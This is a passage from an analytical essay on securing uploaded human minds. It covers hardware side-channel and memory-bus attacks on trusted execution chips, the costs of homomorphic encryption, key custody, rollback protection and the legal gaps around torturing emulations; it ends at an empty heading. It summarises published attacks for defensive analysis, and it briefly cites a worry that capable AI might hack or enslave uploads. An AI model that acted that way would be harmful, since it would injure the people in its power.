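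Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory, the cache. Working inside an ordinary virtual machine with no special privileges, the researchers trained the processor to guess wrongly while it was running the host's own software. This made it load secret data into the cache, and the researchers worked out the data from the traces. Earlier demonstrations had mostly assumed that the attacker already had malicious software on the host, which would have given him easier ways to steal the data.

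VMScape worked on AMD's Zen processors from the first to the fifth generation and on one older Intel family. On a Zen 4 chip it read 32 bytes per second, almost without errors. Copying a one-petabyte emulation at that speed would take about a million years. But a typical strong encryption key is 32 bytes long, so an attacker who had found the key in memory could read it in a second. A thief who had already copied the surgeon's encrypted backup from elsewhere could then use the key to decrypt it.

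The researchers proposed a fix, which Linux's developers adopted, and Root thinks a real attack on modern servers is unlikely. Unlike the thefts from Vastaamo and 23andMe, this was a laboratory demonstration. It is also less relevant to a mind that fills a whole data centre, because she would not share her processors with anyone, though her keys might well sit on a small shared server.

### What the thief needs besides the file

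Vastaamo's database was about 11 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. A human emulation of one petabyte would be about 90,000 times larger. Copying it over a line of one gigabit per second would take three months, and a host that watched its outgoing traffic ought to notice, although the attack on 23andMe went unnoticed for five months. An employee could move it faster by walking out with about 35 large hard drives. A thief who already had an old backup might need to copy only what had changed, which could be much less.

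Running her is the larger obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times normal speed. Vastaamo's extortionist could punish a patient by posting a text file, but torturing one copy of each of 33,000 people for an hour would cost between $660 million and $2.6 billion at those prices. Early extortion of this kind would therefore make sense only if the victims were very rich or the extortionist was a state that already had the hardware.

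But the thief can keep the file and wait for the price to fall. If it halved every two years, an hour that cost $20,000 at first would cost about a dollar after 29 years, and many victims of the original theft would still be alive. The thief can also skip the torture and use the file in cheaper ways, such as running it briefly to get a private detail for an extortion letter. All these estimates are shaky. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), a newsletter post by an amateur who wanted to prevent simulated hells, acknowledges that nobody yet knows what a brain emulation would look like.

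*The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* (Prisco, 2012) quotes the science fiction writer Nigel Seel, who thought that anyone who allows a brain scan has "lost control". Seel's closest comparison was money in a bank, which is also stored electronically and which institutions mostly keep safe. The comparison understates the risk, because a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment or refund the customer.

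Seel wanted his own upload to have strong encryption, a remote location finder and a self-erase function, and Prisco agreed. The last two would probably fail against a competent thief, who could run the copy on an offline machine, where the location finder couldn't send a signal, and delete the self-erase code before starting it. Eckersley made a similar point about shutdown codes for military drones, which an operator could defeat by shorting a fuse or wrapping the antenna in aluminum foil. Encryption doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on the thief running any particular software.

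A stolen mind has one advantage over a stolen database in that she can ask for help. If a thief sold her work to customers, she might get a message to one of them, whereas Vastaamo's files sat on somebody's computer for two years without attracting attention.

### Stolen computing time

So far the thief has had to pay for his hardware, but he might be able to steal that too. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

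Processor time matters this much because an emulation can use it to run more copies of itself. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that someone with a thousand times the resources could have a thousand times the capacity, since the copies would share a goal and need little management. A billionaire who is a poor leader can't do that with employees. Suppose a group of 100 emulated hackers breaks into enough machines to run another 100. The group can now attack twice as many targets, and it can keep doubling until it runs out of weak machines or meets a defence it can't beat. Rival groups would expect this, and Eckersley warned that emulations who feared each other would have reason to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate in unforeseen ways.

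If processor time were cheap to steal, people whose minds had already been stolen would lose two protections. Their captor could run the copies on strangers' computers, so he would no longer face a large hardware bill, and the police couldn't find him by looking for someone paying one.

People already steal processor time. CyberCloud's *Attackers are stealing your CPU* describes two campaigns that its analysts caught with a honeypot, a decoy computer that invites attacks. In one, the attacker guessed passwords until one worked, took full control of the machine and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Mining suits this kind of theft because hacked computers can work independently. An emulation's neurons have to exchange signals constantly, so a thief who spread one mind over scattered machines would have to run it extremely slowly. To run it faster, he would for now need to break into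 a large data centre, where the owner would probably notice that 10,000 chips were busy.

That protection depends on how expensive minds are to run when the technology arrives. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) simulated 100,000 possible histories, with random guesses for the progress of hardware, scanning and neuroscience. In 56% of the histories, hardware arrived last, and a million dollars bought at most one emulation at normal speed. In the rest, hardware became much cheaper while scanning or neuroscience caught up, and in extreme cases a million dollars bought billions of emulations. Sandberg warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses.

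Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slow hardware would make its effects more gradual. They think, with less confidence, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then be among the first emulations. But early scanning could be bad for the people scanned. Any scan made before it can be run has to be stored, perhaps for decades, and is likely to be started in a world where running it is cheap. People who have their brains preserved today are in a similar position, although a thief would have to steal a physical brain rather than copy a file.

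### When openness helps

Eckersley and Sandberg also ask whether researchers should publish emulation software. They conclude that openness makes emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open science and free software because they see some reasons to think security is achievable.

If the software for running scans were open, anyone with the right hardware could run a stolen one. If the software were secret, a thief would also have to steal it or be an insider at one of the few organisations that had it. But secrecy would leave those organisations without competitors and their customers with nowhere else to go. It would also prevent outside experts from finding the flaws that let thieves in. Secrecy is in any case a weak protection for a scan that lasts for decades, because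 the software only has to leak once.

The balance between attackers and defenders has probably shifted since 2014, but not in the same direction for everyone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in May 2025 that, up to 2027, AI would almost certainly make some parts of computer break-ins more effective, and that a gap would open between organisations that kept up with the threat and a larger number that didn't. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws if they have the staff. A participant in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science fiction forum, worried years ago that if capable AI arrived before emulation, it might find a human upload easy to hack or enslave.

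If the forecast is right, both halves of Eckersley and Sandberg's answer could be true. Open software would be fairly safe for a person whose host kept up, and dangerous for one whose host ran its servers as Vastaamo did. Most customers couldn't tell which kind of host they had, as with Vastaamo's patients, who learned of its poor security from the extortionist.

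## What cryptography and secure hardware can and cannot protect

A customer who can't tell a careful host from a careless one would be safer with a host who couldn't harm her even if he tried. Sandberg suggested two technical ways to get closer to this: running the emulation in encrypted form and running it on tamper-resistant hardware. (His other suggestion, that emulations should own their hardware, depends on the law.) Engineers already use both techniques for ordinary software, so we can check what they protect and what their drawbacks are.

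### Computing on data the host can't read

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a host compute on data without decrypting it. The results are also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read them. For example, if a customer encrypts 4 and 5 and the host adds the encrypted numbers, the customer can decrypt the result to get 9. Cryptographers looked for such a method for thirty years before Craig Gentry showed that it was possible, according to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use*.

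In 2010, Gentry and three colleagues published an encryption scheme simple enough to work through by hand. The secret key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), the customer adds a small even number, called the noise, and a random multiple of the key. One encryption of 1 is 37 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 37,044, and another is 52 × 1,001 + 8 + 1 = 52,061. To decrypt, she divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd. The remainders are 7 and 9, both odd, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

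The host can multiply 37,044 by 52,061 without knowing the key. The product leaves a remainder of 7 × 9 = 63 when the customer divides it by 1,001. That is odd, so she reads 1, which is the right answer for 1 × 1. (Real keys have to be vastly longer, or the host could find them by trial and error.)

Without the noise, every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of the key, and the host could work out the key from a few of them. But the noise grows with each multiplication. If the host multiplies the product by itself, the remainder should be 63 × 63 = 3,969. But no remainder can be larger than 1,000, so it wraps around to 966, which is even, and the customer reads 0 when the answer is 1.

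Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. The customer gives the host an encrypted copy of the secret key, and when the noise gets too high, the host uses that copy to run the decryption procedure on encrypted inputs. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit, with only the noise that the procedure adds, and the host never sees the bit or the key.

Most work on encrypted neural networks uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs long lists of approximate numbers into one encrypted object. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplications use up a limited number of levels, which bootstrapping restores, though it takes time and loses a little accuracy. CKKS can only add and multiply, so it can't directly apply a rule such as "fire if the voltage passes this threshold". Programmers replace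 the rule with a polynomial that approximates it over a range chosen in advance, and a wider range takes more multiplications. Each replacement adds a small error. A model running at 1,000 steps a second would take about 30 billion steps a year, and nobody knows whether a mind could tolerate the accumulated error.

### What encryption costs

Computing on encrypted data (homomorphic computing) is more than 100,000 times slower than normal computing on ordinary processors, according to research cited in *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025). In March 2026 Intel demonstrated its Heracles chip, which The Stack reports is about 5,000 times faster at homomorphic computing than Intel's best ordinary processors. If the two figures are comparable, encrypted work on Heracles would still be about 20 times slower than unencrypted work on an ordinary processor. Even without encryption,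 an emulation would need chips much faster than an ordinary processor.

The most useful recent measurements come from language models, which, like brain models, are large networks of weighted connections. *Cerium* (2025) reported the first encrypted run of Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Processing a prompt took 43 seconds on several graphics chips. In September 2026 Fan and colleagues processed 128 tokens (word pieces) with the same model in 366 seconds on a single Nvidia H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the job takes about two trillion operations, which an H100 could do in two milliseconds at its peak speed and perhaps ten in practice. Encryption therefore makes the job roughly 10,000 to 50,000 times slower on one chip.

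These tests ran the network through once, but a mind has to run in a loop because its state at one moment determines its state at the next. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) tested such a loop with GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, feeding each new token back into the model without the server decrypting anything. Each token took 544 seconds on an H100, down from 4,715 before optimisation. Without encryption, an H100 needs only a few milliseconds per token, so the encrypted loop was roughly 100,000 times slower.

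Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute estimates that a model of the human brain with simple spiking neurons needs 10^18 operations per second and 8,000 terabytes of memory. However, the factors it lists (10^15 connections, 1,000 steps per second and 10 operations per step) multiply to 10^19. The one-chip result from You and colleagues works out at about 22 billion useful operations per second, which gives the following rough numbers of chips for a human mind running at normal speed.

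| Model in the 2008 roadmap | Operations per second | H100s without encryption, at peak speed | H100s with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons, as printed | 10^18 | 1,000 | 46 million |
| Spiking neurons, from the factors | 10^19 | 10,000 | 460 million |
| Detailed electrical model of each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million | 460 billion |

At $2 an hour for each chip, 46 million chips would cost $92 million an hour. They would use about 32 gigawatts, roughly as much electricity as Britain uses on average. If the host used only 1,000 chips, one day of the encrypted surgeon's life would take about 126 years to run.

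Even these figures are probably too low. In Fan and colleagues' test, the server held the model's weights unencrypted, and only the user's text was secret. An emulated person would also need to hide her connection strengths, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. Memory needs would grow too. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that a 16-bit weight becomes about 110 times larger under typical encryption settings, which would turn 8,000 terabytes into 880,000. *Cerium* cut memory needs more than a hundredfold, but its method works on unencrypted weights.

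The roadmap describes simulations that compute only when a neuron fires, which saves work because most neurons are silent most of the time. Encryption rules this out, because a host who could see which parts of the model were busy would learn something about the upload's thoughts. An encrypted program therefore has to update every connection at every step. The pattern of connections must be hidden too, and the simplest way to do that is to treat every pair of neurons as possibly connected. That means processing 10^22 pairs instead of 10^15 connections, though cleverer methods would reduce the extra computation.

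Adding chips gives only a limited speedup, because each step has to wait for the one before. Bootstrapping takes 18.8 milliseconds on one H100 and 11.5 on eight. If every simulated millisecond used up the budget of levels and so required bootstrapping, the mind would run at least eleven times slower than a living brain on any number of today's chips.

In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano guessed that homomorphic encryption might eventually slow computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He thought special methods might bring the total cost down to as little as double the unencrypted cost, because the host can be allowed to know that it is running a brain and only the brain's state has to stay secret. He also considered 10,000 times plausible. If the price of computing halved every two years and encryption got no better, then in about 31 years an hour of encrypted computation would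 cost what an unencrypted hour costs today.

### Chips that keep secrets from their owner

A trusted execution environment slows computation much less. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and decrypts it only inside the chip. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) reports that PipeLLM, a system that uses graphics chips with this feature, slowed large language models by less than 20%.

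The surgeon's friends would also need to verify that the host had such a chip, which they could do through a procedure called attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The friends check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program she agreed to run in. If both are right, they send the chip the key that decrypts her file, using a channel that only this chip can read. The signing key must stay secret, because anyone who extracted it from one chip could use an ordinary computer to send her friends a false fingerprint.

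Researchers extracted such keys in the autumn of 2025 in three attacks, each using a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing about $50. It behaved normally while the computer started, so the chip's checks found nothing wrong. Afterwards it redirected some memory addresses, which let the researchers read protected data on Intel chips and make a tampered AMD machine pass attestation.
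- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploited the fact that the memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. The researchers could therefore recognise repeated values as they passed by, and they recovered an Intel chip's signing key. Their equipment cost less than $1,000.
- TEE.fail, from largely the same group, did this to newer Intel and AMD servers. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could also pass off work as running on Nvidia's protected graphics chips when it wasn't.

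Intel and AMD replied that these products' security guarantees don't cover attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and AMD said it didn't plan to release a fix. That position is reasonable for a bank that mostly trusts its cloud provider and mainly fears other customers and dishonest remote staff. It doesn't help an uploaded person who fears her host, because the host can open the server at any time.

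Better chips could encrypt memory so that the same data looked different each time, and could detect tampering. But Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* points out that physical objects can't be perfectly secure, since even a fairly weak laser can cut through any material given enough time. The essay therefore proposes making break-ins too expensive to be worthwhile. A thief would spend far more to open a chip holding a person's whole mind than one holding her credit card number, and he could practise on other chips of the same model.

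### Keys in several hands

The surgeon could also avoid having any single place where a thief could find her key. Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret so that, for example, any two of three people can recover it and one alone learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 7. She draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives her three friends the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two points determine the line, which crosses the axis at 7, but any number of lines pass through a single point. (The real method uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint at all.)

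Suppose five friends hold shares of an uploaded mind's encryption key, and any three of them can combine their shares to recover it. Over some period, each friend has a 10% chance of losing their share and a 10% chance of having it stolen. If these events are independent, the chance that the key is lost is about 0.9%, and so is the chance that someone steals it. With a single holder, each chance would be 10%. The upload is also less vulnerable by Chomanski's measure, since it can leave encrypted backups with many hosts without letting any of them read it.

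Modern versions of secret sharing let an uploaded person's friends, each holding a share of her key, decrypt a result together without reassembling the key. But someone still has to run her. If she runs under homomorphic encryption, her friends have to decrypt every word she says to the outside world. Without homomorphic encryption, the host needs the key, or a chip that holds it, from the moment she starts running.

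She could instead split the mind between two companies. Each would hold random-looking numbers that add up to the true values when combined with the other's, and the companies would exchange messages to do the multiplications. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* reports that BumbleBee, a system that combines this method with homomorphic encryption, takes about eight minutes per token for a seven-billion-weight language model. Fan and colleagues add that such systems send huge amounts of data between the parties and depend on the companies not colluding. If the two companies merged, the surgeon would again depend on a single host.

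### Hiding a key inside a program

Program obfuscation would let an uploaded mind hold its own key. It scrambles a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can see how it works or read any secrets inside it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that perfect scrambling is impossible for some programs. Cryptographers have since aimed for a weaker guarantee called indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that nobody can tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from if both are the same size and give the same output for every input. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that most cryptographers consider reasonable.

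Christiano would use program obfuscation to give an emulation a home, a simple virtual environment that the person controls completely. An obfuscated program, the controller, advances the person and the home one step at a time. The key exists only inside the controller. The host gives the controller the encrypted state and a new input. The controller checks its own signature on the state, decrypts it, computes the next step, encrypts and signs the result, and returns it to the host.

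He estimates that obfuscation slows a program by a factor nearer to 10 billion than to 10, so he wouldn't obfuscate the whole brain model. The host would do nearly all of the work under homomorphic encryption, and the small obfuscated controller would only verify and decrypt the results. If the controller needed a million operations per second of the person's life, obfuscation would raise that to 10^16, about what ten H100s can do in a second at peak speed. Nobody has obfuscated a program nearly that demanding, and the cryptography could still have a flaw. The home's software could too, and an attacker could try trillions of inputs to find it.

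### Which powers remain

Encrypting a mind takes away fewer of its host's powers than one might expect. In this table, "sealed home" means Christiano's obfuscated design, and "rollback protection" stops a host from restarting a program from an old state.

| Power of the host | Encryption alone | Sealed home with rollback protection |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Blocked | Blocked |
| Edit | He can damage her blindly, and change whole regions if he knows where they are stored | Blocked, because the home rejects an altered state |
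| Control all input | He may still be able to send signals, but can't see how she responds | She decides what to let in, but he can cut her off |
| Copy | Not blocked | He can copy the file, but the copy can't live through anything new |
| Start | Not blocked | Only from her latest state, apart from exact replays |
| Rewind | Not blocked | Only for exact replays |
| Fork | Not blocked | Only with her permission, apart from exact replays |
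| Change speed | Not blocked | Not blocked, though she can sometimes notice |
| Stop | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Delete | Not blocked | Not blocked |

The row about editing shows a weakness of homomorphic encryption used alone. Because it lets strangers compute on secret data, a malicious host can run a different computation from the one he promised. If he knows which numbers represent the neurons that signal pain, he can increase them all without reading any of them. Fan and colleagues assume a host who follows the agreed procedure but is curious about the data. To defend against a malicious host, the surgeon's software would need proof that he had done the right calculation, and Christiano's controller would check that proof.

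Encryption protects an uploaded person's secrets better than it protects her from torture. An interrogator gains nothing from an emulation whose answers he can't read, and an employer can't sell work he can't decrypt. But a sadist may be satisfied to know that he is sending pain signals to the encrypted emulation, and an extortionist can show the victim's family the program he is running. To stop them, the emulation must reject signals from anyone the uploaded person hasn't approved.

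An uploaded mind could check its speed using timestamps signed by a trusted outside service. A host running it a thousand times too fast could hide this only by showing it timestamps from the future, which he can't forge. A host running it too slowly could hide this by delivering old timestamps late, and the mind would learn the true date only from someone whose messages he couldn't delay.

### Stopping the host from going back

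Christiano's simplest form of rollback protection uses a small tamper-proof device with a secret key and a counter. Whenever the surgeon receives an input, the device signs it together with the current count, then adds one. Her home accepts only an input with the next number. If an interrogator takes her to step 740 and then restores the state he saved at step 500, the home accepts only number 501, but the device will sign a new question only with number 741 or higher.

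The interrogator still has the inputs that the device signed the first time. He can use them to replay steps 501 to 740, but he learns nothing new because the surgeon will respond exactly as before. Replay may still be enough for a torturer, who could record one terrible hour and rerun it a thousand times. Bostrom and the defenders of Unification disagree about whether that would cause a thousand hours of pain.

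Sinisa Matetic and colleagues reported in *ROTE* (2017) that the counters in Intel's secure processors took up to a quarter of a second to update and wore out after about a million updates. An uploaded person who received ten inputs a second would wear one out in about 28 hours. *ROTE* instead had a group of machines keep count for one another, so an attacker would have to reset every machine in the group to its initial state to roll back the count.

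Christiano also describes a version for simpler devices that hold two secrets and will reveal only one of them. The home turns each new input into a string of 100 bits and asks the host for one secret from each of 100 devices, with each bit determining which one. A different input would give a different string, so at least one device would have to reveal its other secret, which it can't do. Each device works only once, so ten inputs a second would use up 86 million devices a day. The scheme therefore suits someone who rarely hears from outside.

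An outside service she trusted could do the counting, but every input would have to travel there and back. A reader commenting on *Secure homes for digital people* suggests using a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Her home could accept only inputs that appeared in the ledger, so the host couldn't give her two different histories without producing a convincing false ledger. The reader also doubts that such schemes will ever become practical.

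These methods protect her only from the moment she adopts them. A thief with a copy from the previous day could run it without any counter. The scanning laboratory's raw images would be just as useful to him, so someone would have to destroy them and prove it, and it is hard to prove that data has been destroyed.

Rollback protection also conflicts with backups. If a fire destroyed the device that held an uploaded person's count, every copy of her file might survive, but none could run. The manufacturer could supply a replacement with the right count, but it could then do the same for a thief who falsely reported a fire. She has to choose how many people must approve her restoration, and requiring more of them makes both theft and rescue harder.

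### Copies that physics forbids

Quantum mechanics might provide the same protection without a trusted manufacturer, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists measure how similar two quantum states are by their overlap, which is 0 if an experiment can always tell them apart and 1 if they are the same. Let s be the overlap of two states. If a machine could copy both, the overlap of the resulting pairs would be s × s. Quantum processes never change the overlap, so s has to equal s × s, which is true only for 0 and 1. A machine can therefore copy both states only if they are identical or perfectly distinguishable, like the 0s and 1s in an ordinary computer.

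In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether the no-cloning theorem limits how well anyone could scan, copy and predict a human brain. He considers the question open, because he can imagine either answer being true in a world that fits all known physics and biology. The limit would matter only if tiny quantum events had large effects on what a person does. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in neurons would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, far too fast to take part in thinking. But Aaronson's argument doesn't need these states to last, only for chaotic processes in the brain to amplify small quantum differences. He is sceptical of the picture he builds on this idea.

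Even if Aaronson's picture were right and nobody could make an exact copy of a living brain, that wouldn't protect anyone who had already been uploaded. Whatever the scanner captured would be ordinary data, which could be copied, and a thief who wanted passwords or labor wouldn't need an exact copy of the brain.

The theorem could still protect an upload whose home was designed to use it. Christiano proposes a small quantum computer that holds a secret quantum state. Before each step, the home makes the quantum computer irreversibly change the secret and prove that it has done so. Nobody can copy the secret, so nobody can run two different continuations of the person. He gives this at least an 85% chance of working but says it needs new ideas and analysis. It would fail against someone with a quantum computer large enough to run the whole home, because they could reverse each step.

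### Who holds the key

The natural way for an uploaded person to avoid depending on a host is self-custody, which means controlling the keys herself. Cryptocurrency owners have tried this on a large scale. Anyone who knows the key to a bitcoin account can spend the money, and no bank can replace a lost key.

Many bitcoin owners have lost their keys. In 2020 the analysis company Chainalysis estimated that about a fifth of all bitcoin, some 3.7 million coins, was probably lost. Stefan Thomas, a programmer in San Francisco, forgot the password to a device holding the keys to 7,002 bitcoins. The device allowed ten guesses, and by early 2021 he had used eight. Chainalysis's estimate partly reflects the early years, when coins were worth almost nothing and owners were careless, and people would presumably take more care of a key to their own minds. But even careful people can forget a password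 or lose a device in a fire, and an emulation who lost her key couldn't be restarted.

Some cryptocurrency owners have given up their keys under threat. In January 2025 kidnappers in France took David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a large ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder before the police freed him. The security company CertiK counted 72 confirmed physical attacks on cryptocurrency owners in 2025, 75% more than the year before. An owner who can spend the money in a minute can be forced to do so just as quickly, and good cryptography makes him a more attractive target because thieves have no easier way to get the money.

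Requiring several people to agree helps only if they can see what they are agreeing to. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, where several employees had to approve each large transfer. The thieves had altered the web page the employees used, so they approved what looked like a routine payment. An uploaded person's friends could be deceived in a similar way. Suppose a kidnapper has stolen a locked copy of her and also has an older, unlocked copy. The kidnapper could show her friends the older copy, who sincerely believes that her server is failing and begs them to release the key. She would share the stolen copy's memories, so no question they asked would expose her.

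A person with a body who holds their own cryptographic key can at least keep it separate from themselves. An emulation's key has to be on the same machine as her unless friends, a chip or an obfuscated program holds it. If she can read the key, anyone who can read her data can get it too, and so can anyone who persuades her to reveal it. If she gave up the ability to inspect her own code, as Christiano suggests, she would be like a bank employee who can truthfully tell a robber that she can't open the safe, which helps only if the robber believes her.

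### Deletion without coercion

One proposal takes this idea to its limit with a mind whose inner defences are so strong that a hostile host could only delete or ignore it. The surgeon's home would refuse every signal she hadn't approved, block every sensation above a level she had set, and let her pause herself for as long as she liked.

The thief could still do more to her than the proposal suggests. If he cut off all contact, she would be alone in a comfortable house and would have to choose between solitary confinement and pausing without knowing whether anyone would ever restart her. He could also threaten her family that he would delete her instead of torturing her. This threat would still be profitable, because people pay ransoms to get back living relatives, but it wouldn't work if the family held another copy that could run.

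Strong defences also make rescue harder. Suppose a stroke-like software fault left an upload in agony and unable to give the command to pause. Even a kind host could only switch her off, because the defences that block a torturer's changes would also block a doctor's. She could give her friends the power to authorise a repair in advance, but that would give attackers a reason to kidnap or deceive them.

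### Secrecy for the captor

Encryption hides whatever is in the machine from everyone without the key, and the person with the key might be the abuser. A thief with an ordinary unencrypted copy of the surgeon could run her inside a trusted execution environment at a cloud company. The hardware would keep what he did secret without giving her any of the protections described above. Even an honest company would have no way of knowing what it was running. Hiding her would also be cheaper than protecting her, because he needs to hide her only from inspectors, who probably wouldn't attach a circuit board to the memory.

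Police could look for heavy use of computing power, since a single emulation might at first need thousands of chips, and few customers besides AI companies rent that many. But from outside, an encrypted brain model might look much like an encrypted language model. Heavy computing use would also become a less reliable sign as hardware got cheaper.

Attestation could help inspectors as well as customers. A regulator could approve homes that meet a standard, such as always giving the person a working line to an outside body, and require every large computing centre to prove that any emulations on its machines run inside approved homes. Inspectors would then know that the person could call for help, but would learn nothing she thought or said. This works only for machines that take part, and only while the signing keys are safe, so a host could use the same $1,000 of equipment to fake the proof.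 Inspectors would also need some way to recognise an emulation that its captor had disguised as another kind of program.

Another proposal is an association whose members deal only with one another, accept surprise inspections of their computers, and use force to keep outsiders from acquiring the technology. Critics compare the inspections to random searches of every home for child abuse, which would find some victims but which hardly anyone would accept. Inspections threaten an emulation's privacy more than a householder's, because an inspector with access to the computer she runs on could see and copy her thoughts.

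Hanson's sealed spur would expose much less. It is a copy of an inspector that looks at everything, reports a single yes or no, and then ends. But the people inspected would have to trust that the seal held, and the inspectors would have to trust that the host had shown the spur the real machine. Somebody would also need the authority to send the spur in when the host objects, and sometimes when the uploaded person on the machine objects.

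## What existing and proposed law would forbid

Searching a server without its owner's consent requires legal authority, and a court can punish what the search finds only if a law forbids it. Suppose a thief copies the surgeon's scan from the company that stores it, runs it on a server in his basement and tortures the upload because he enjoys it. He demands no money, and the surgeon is dead because scanning destroyed her brain. Prosecutors in most countries could charge him with stealing the file but would have trouble charging him with the torture.

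### Laws that protect the file

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access programs or data on a computer without authority, with a maximum sentence of two years. The maximum rises to five years if the intruder meant to commit a further serious crime. Extortion would qualify, but torturing an emulation would qualify only if another law already made it a serious crime. Running a stolen copy isn't unauthorised access if the thief uses his own server.

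A dishonest employee who misuses a scan might not be guilty of hacking under US federal law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer looked up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that the federal hacking statute doesn't cover people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. A technician whose job includes handling scans could make the same argument, though he might still be guilty of theft.

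The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health and biometric data special protection, and Finland's regulator fined the therapy company Vastaamo €608,000 under it. But the GDPR does not cover the personal data of the dead, for which member states may make their own rules. Denmark protects such data for ten years after death, but a scan would be worth stealing for much longer. If the surgeon were still alive in her own body, she could demand that the thief erase the file, though he might point out that the GDPR exempts what a private person does for purely personal purposes.

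Copyright protects original works, and a faithful scan may not be one. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a US appeals court denied copyright in detailed digital models of Toyota's cars because they copied the cars and added nothing original. By that reasoning, the more accurate an emulation is, the weaker the copyright in it. The publisher of the software that runs the emulation would have a better claim and could sue a thief for using the software without a licence.

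Trade secret law might be the quickest way to stop the torture. A company that keeps its customers' scans secret, and profits from doing so, could sue under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In extreme cases, the act lets a judge order officers to seize the thief's equipment without warning him. But the claim would belong to the company, which could drop or settle it, and the surgeon would have no say.

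### Laws that protect the person

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* defines torture as severe physical or mental pain that someone intentionally inflicts on "a person" for purposes such as getting information, punishing or coercing. The purpose can involve a third person, so hurting a copy to frighten the original would fit. The man in the basement has no such purpose, although the list is open-ended and a court might add cruelty to it. He is also a private individual, and the definition covers only pain that an official inflicts, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in.

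That last condition is less strict than it looks. According to the Committee Against Torture's *General Comment No. 2* (2007), a state bears responsibility if its authorities know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that private people are torturing someone and don't make a proper effort to stop and punish them. The committee, which monitors the treaty, has applied this to domestic violence and trafficking. If a neighbour reported the basement and the police refused to look because the victim was software, the state would be in breach, provided that an emulation counts as a person. The thief would not be in breach, because the treaty binds only states.

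UNODC's *Convention against Torture* notes that countries can define torture more broadly in their own law than the convention does. California's penal code covers torture by private people, including torture for a sadistic purpose. But it requires great bodily injury, and an emulation has no body.

The United Nations convention doesn't define "person". The surgeon's lawyer could argue that the treaty exists to protect anyone who can suffer severe pain inflicted by an official, and that she remembers being a person and can plead for mercy. The other side would answer that the drafters meant human beings, and that the human surgeon died in the scanning laboratory. Her heirs would have inherited her house, and the emulation would start with no property, citizenship or birth certificate.

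If an uploaded mind counted as a person, slavery law would more easily cover a thief who held her in private. Allain's *Slavery Convention* explains that the 1926 treaty of that name defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any of "the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The definition doesn't require an official's involvement or forced labour. The thief can lend, sell or destroy the upload, so he would be holding a slave even if he never gave her a task. The treaty also defines the slave trade to include acquiring a person in order to enslave them, so dealers in stolen scans might be slave traders. They would argue that a file nobody has run is not yet a person.

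An honest hosting company that owned its customers' files would also exercise powers of ownership over them, so a country that recognised emulations as persons would have to rewrite ordinary hosting contracts. Some loans would become illegal too, because a 1956 treaty that supplements the first forbids debt bondage. In the text Allain quotes, this includes a debtor pledging the services of "a person under his control". If an uploaded lawyer promised a bank her copy's labor as security for a loan, and the copy's work didn't reduce the debt, the copy would be in debt bondage.

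The Statute of the International Criminal Court uses the 1926 definition of slavery and applies to individuals. But enslavement is a crime against humanity under the Statute only when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and one person with a single victim could hardly carry out such an attack.

### New rules on brain data

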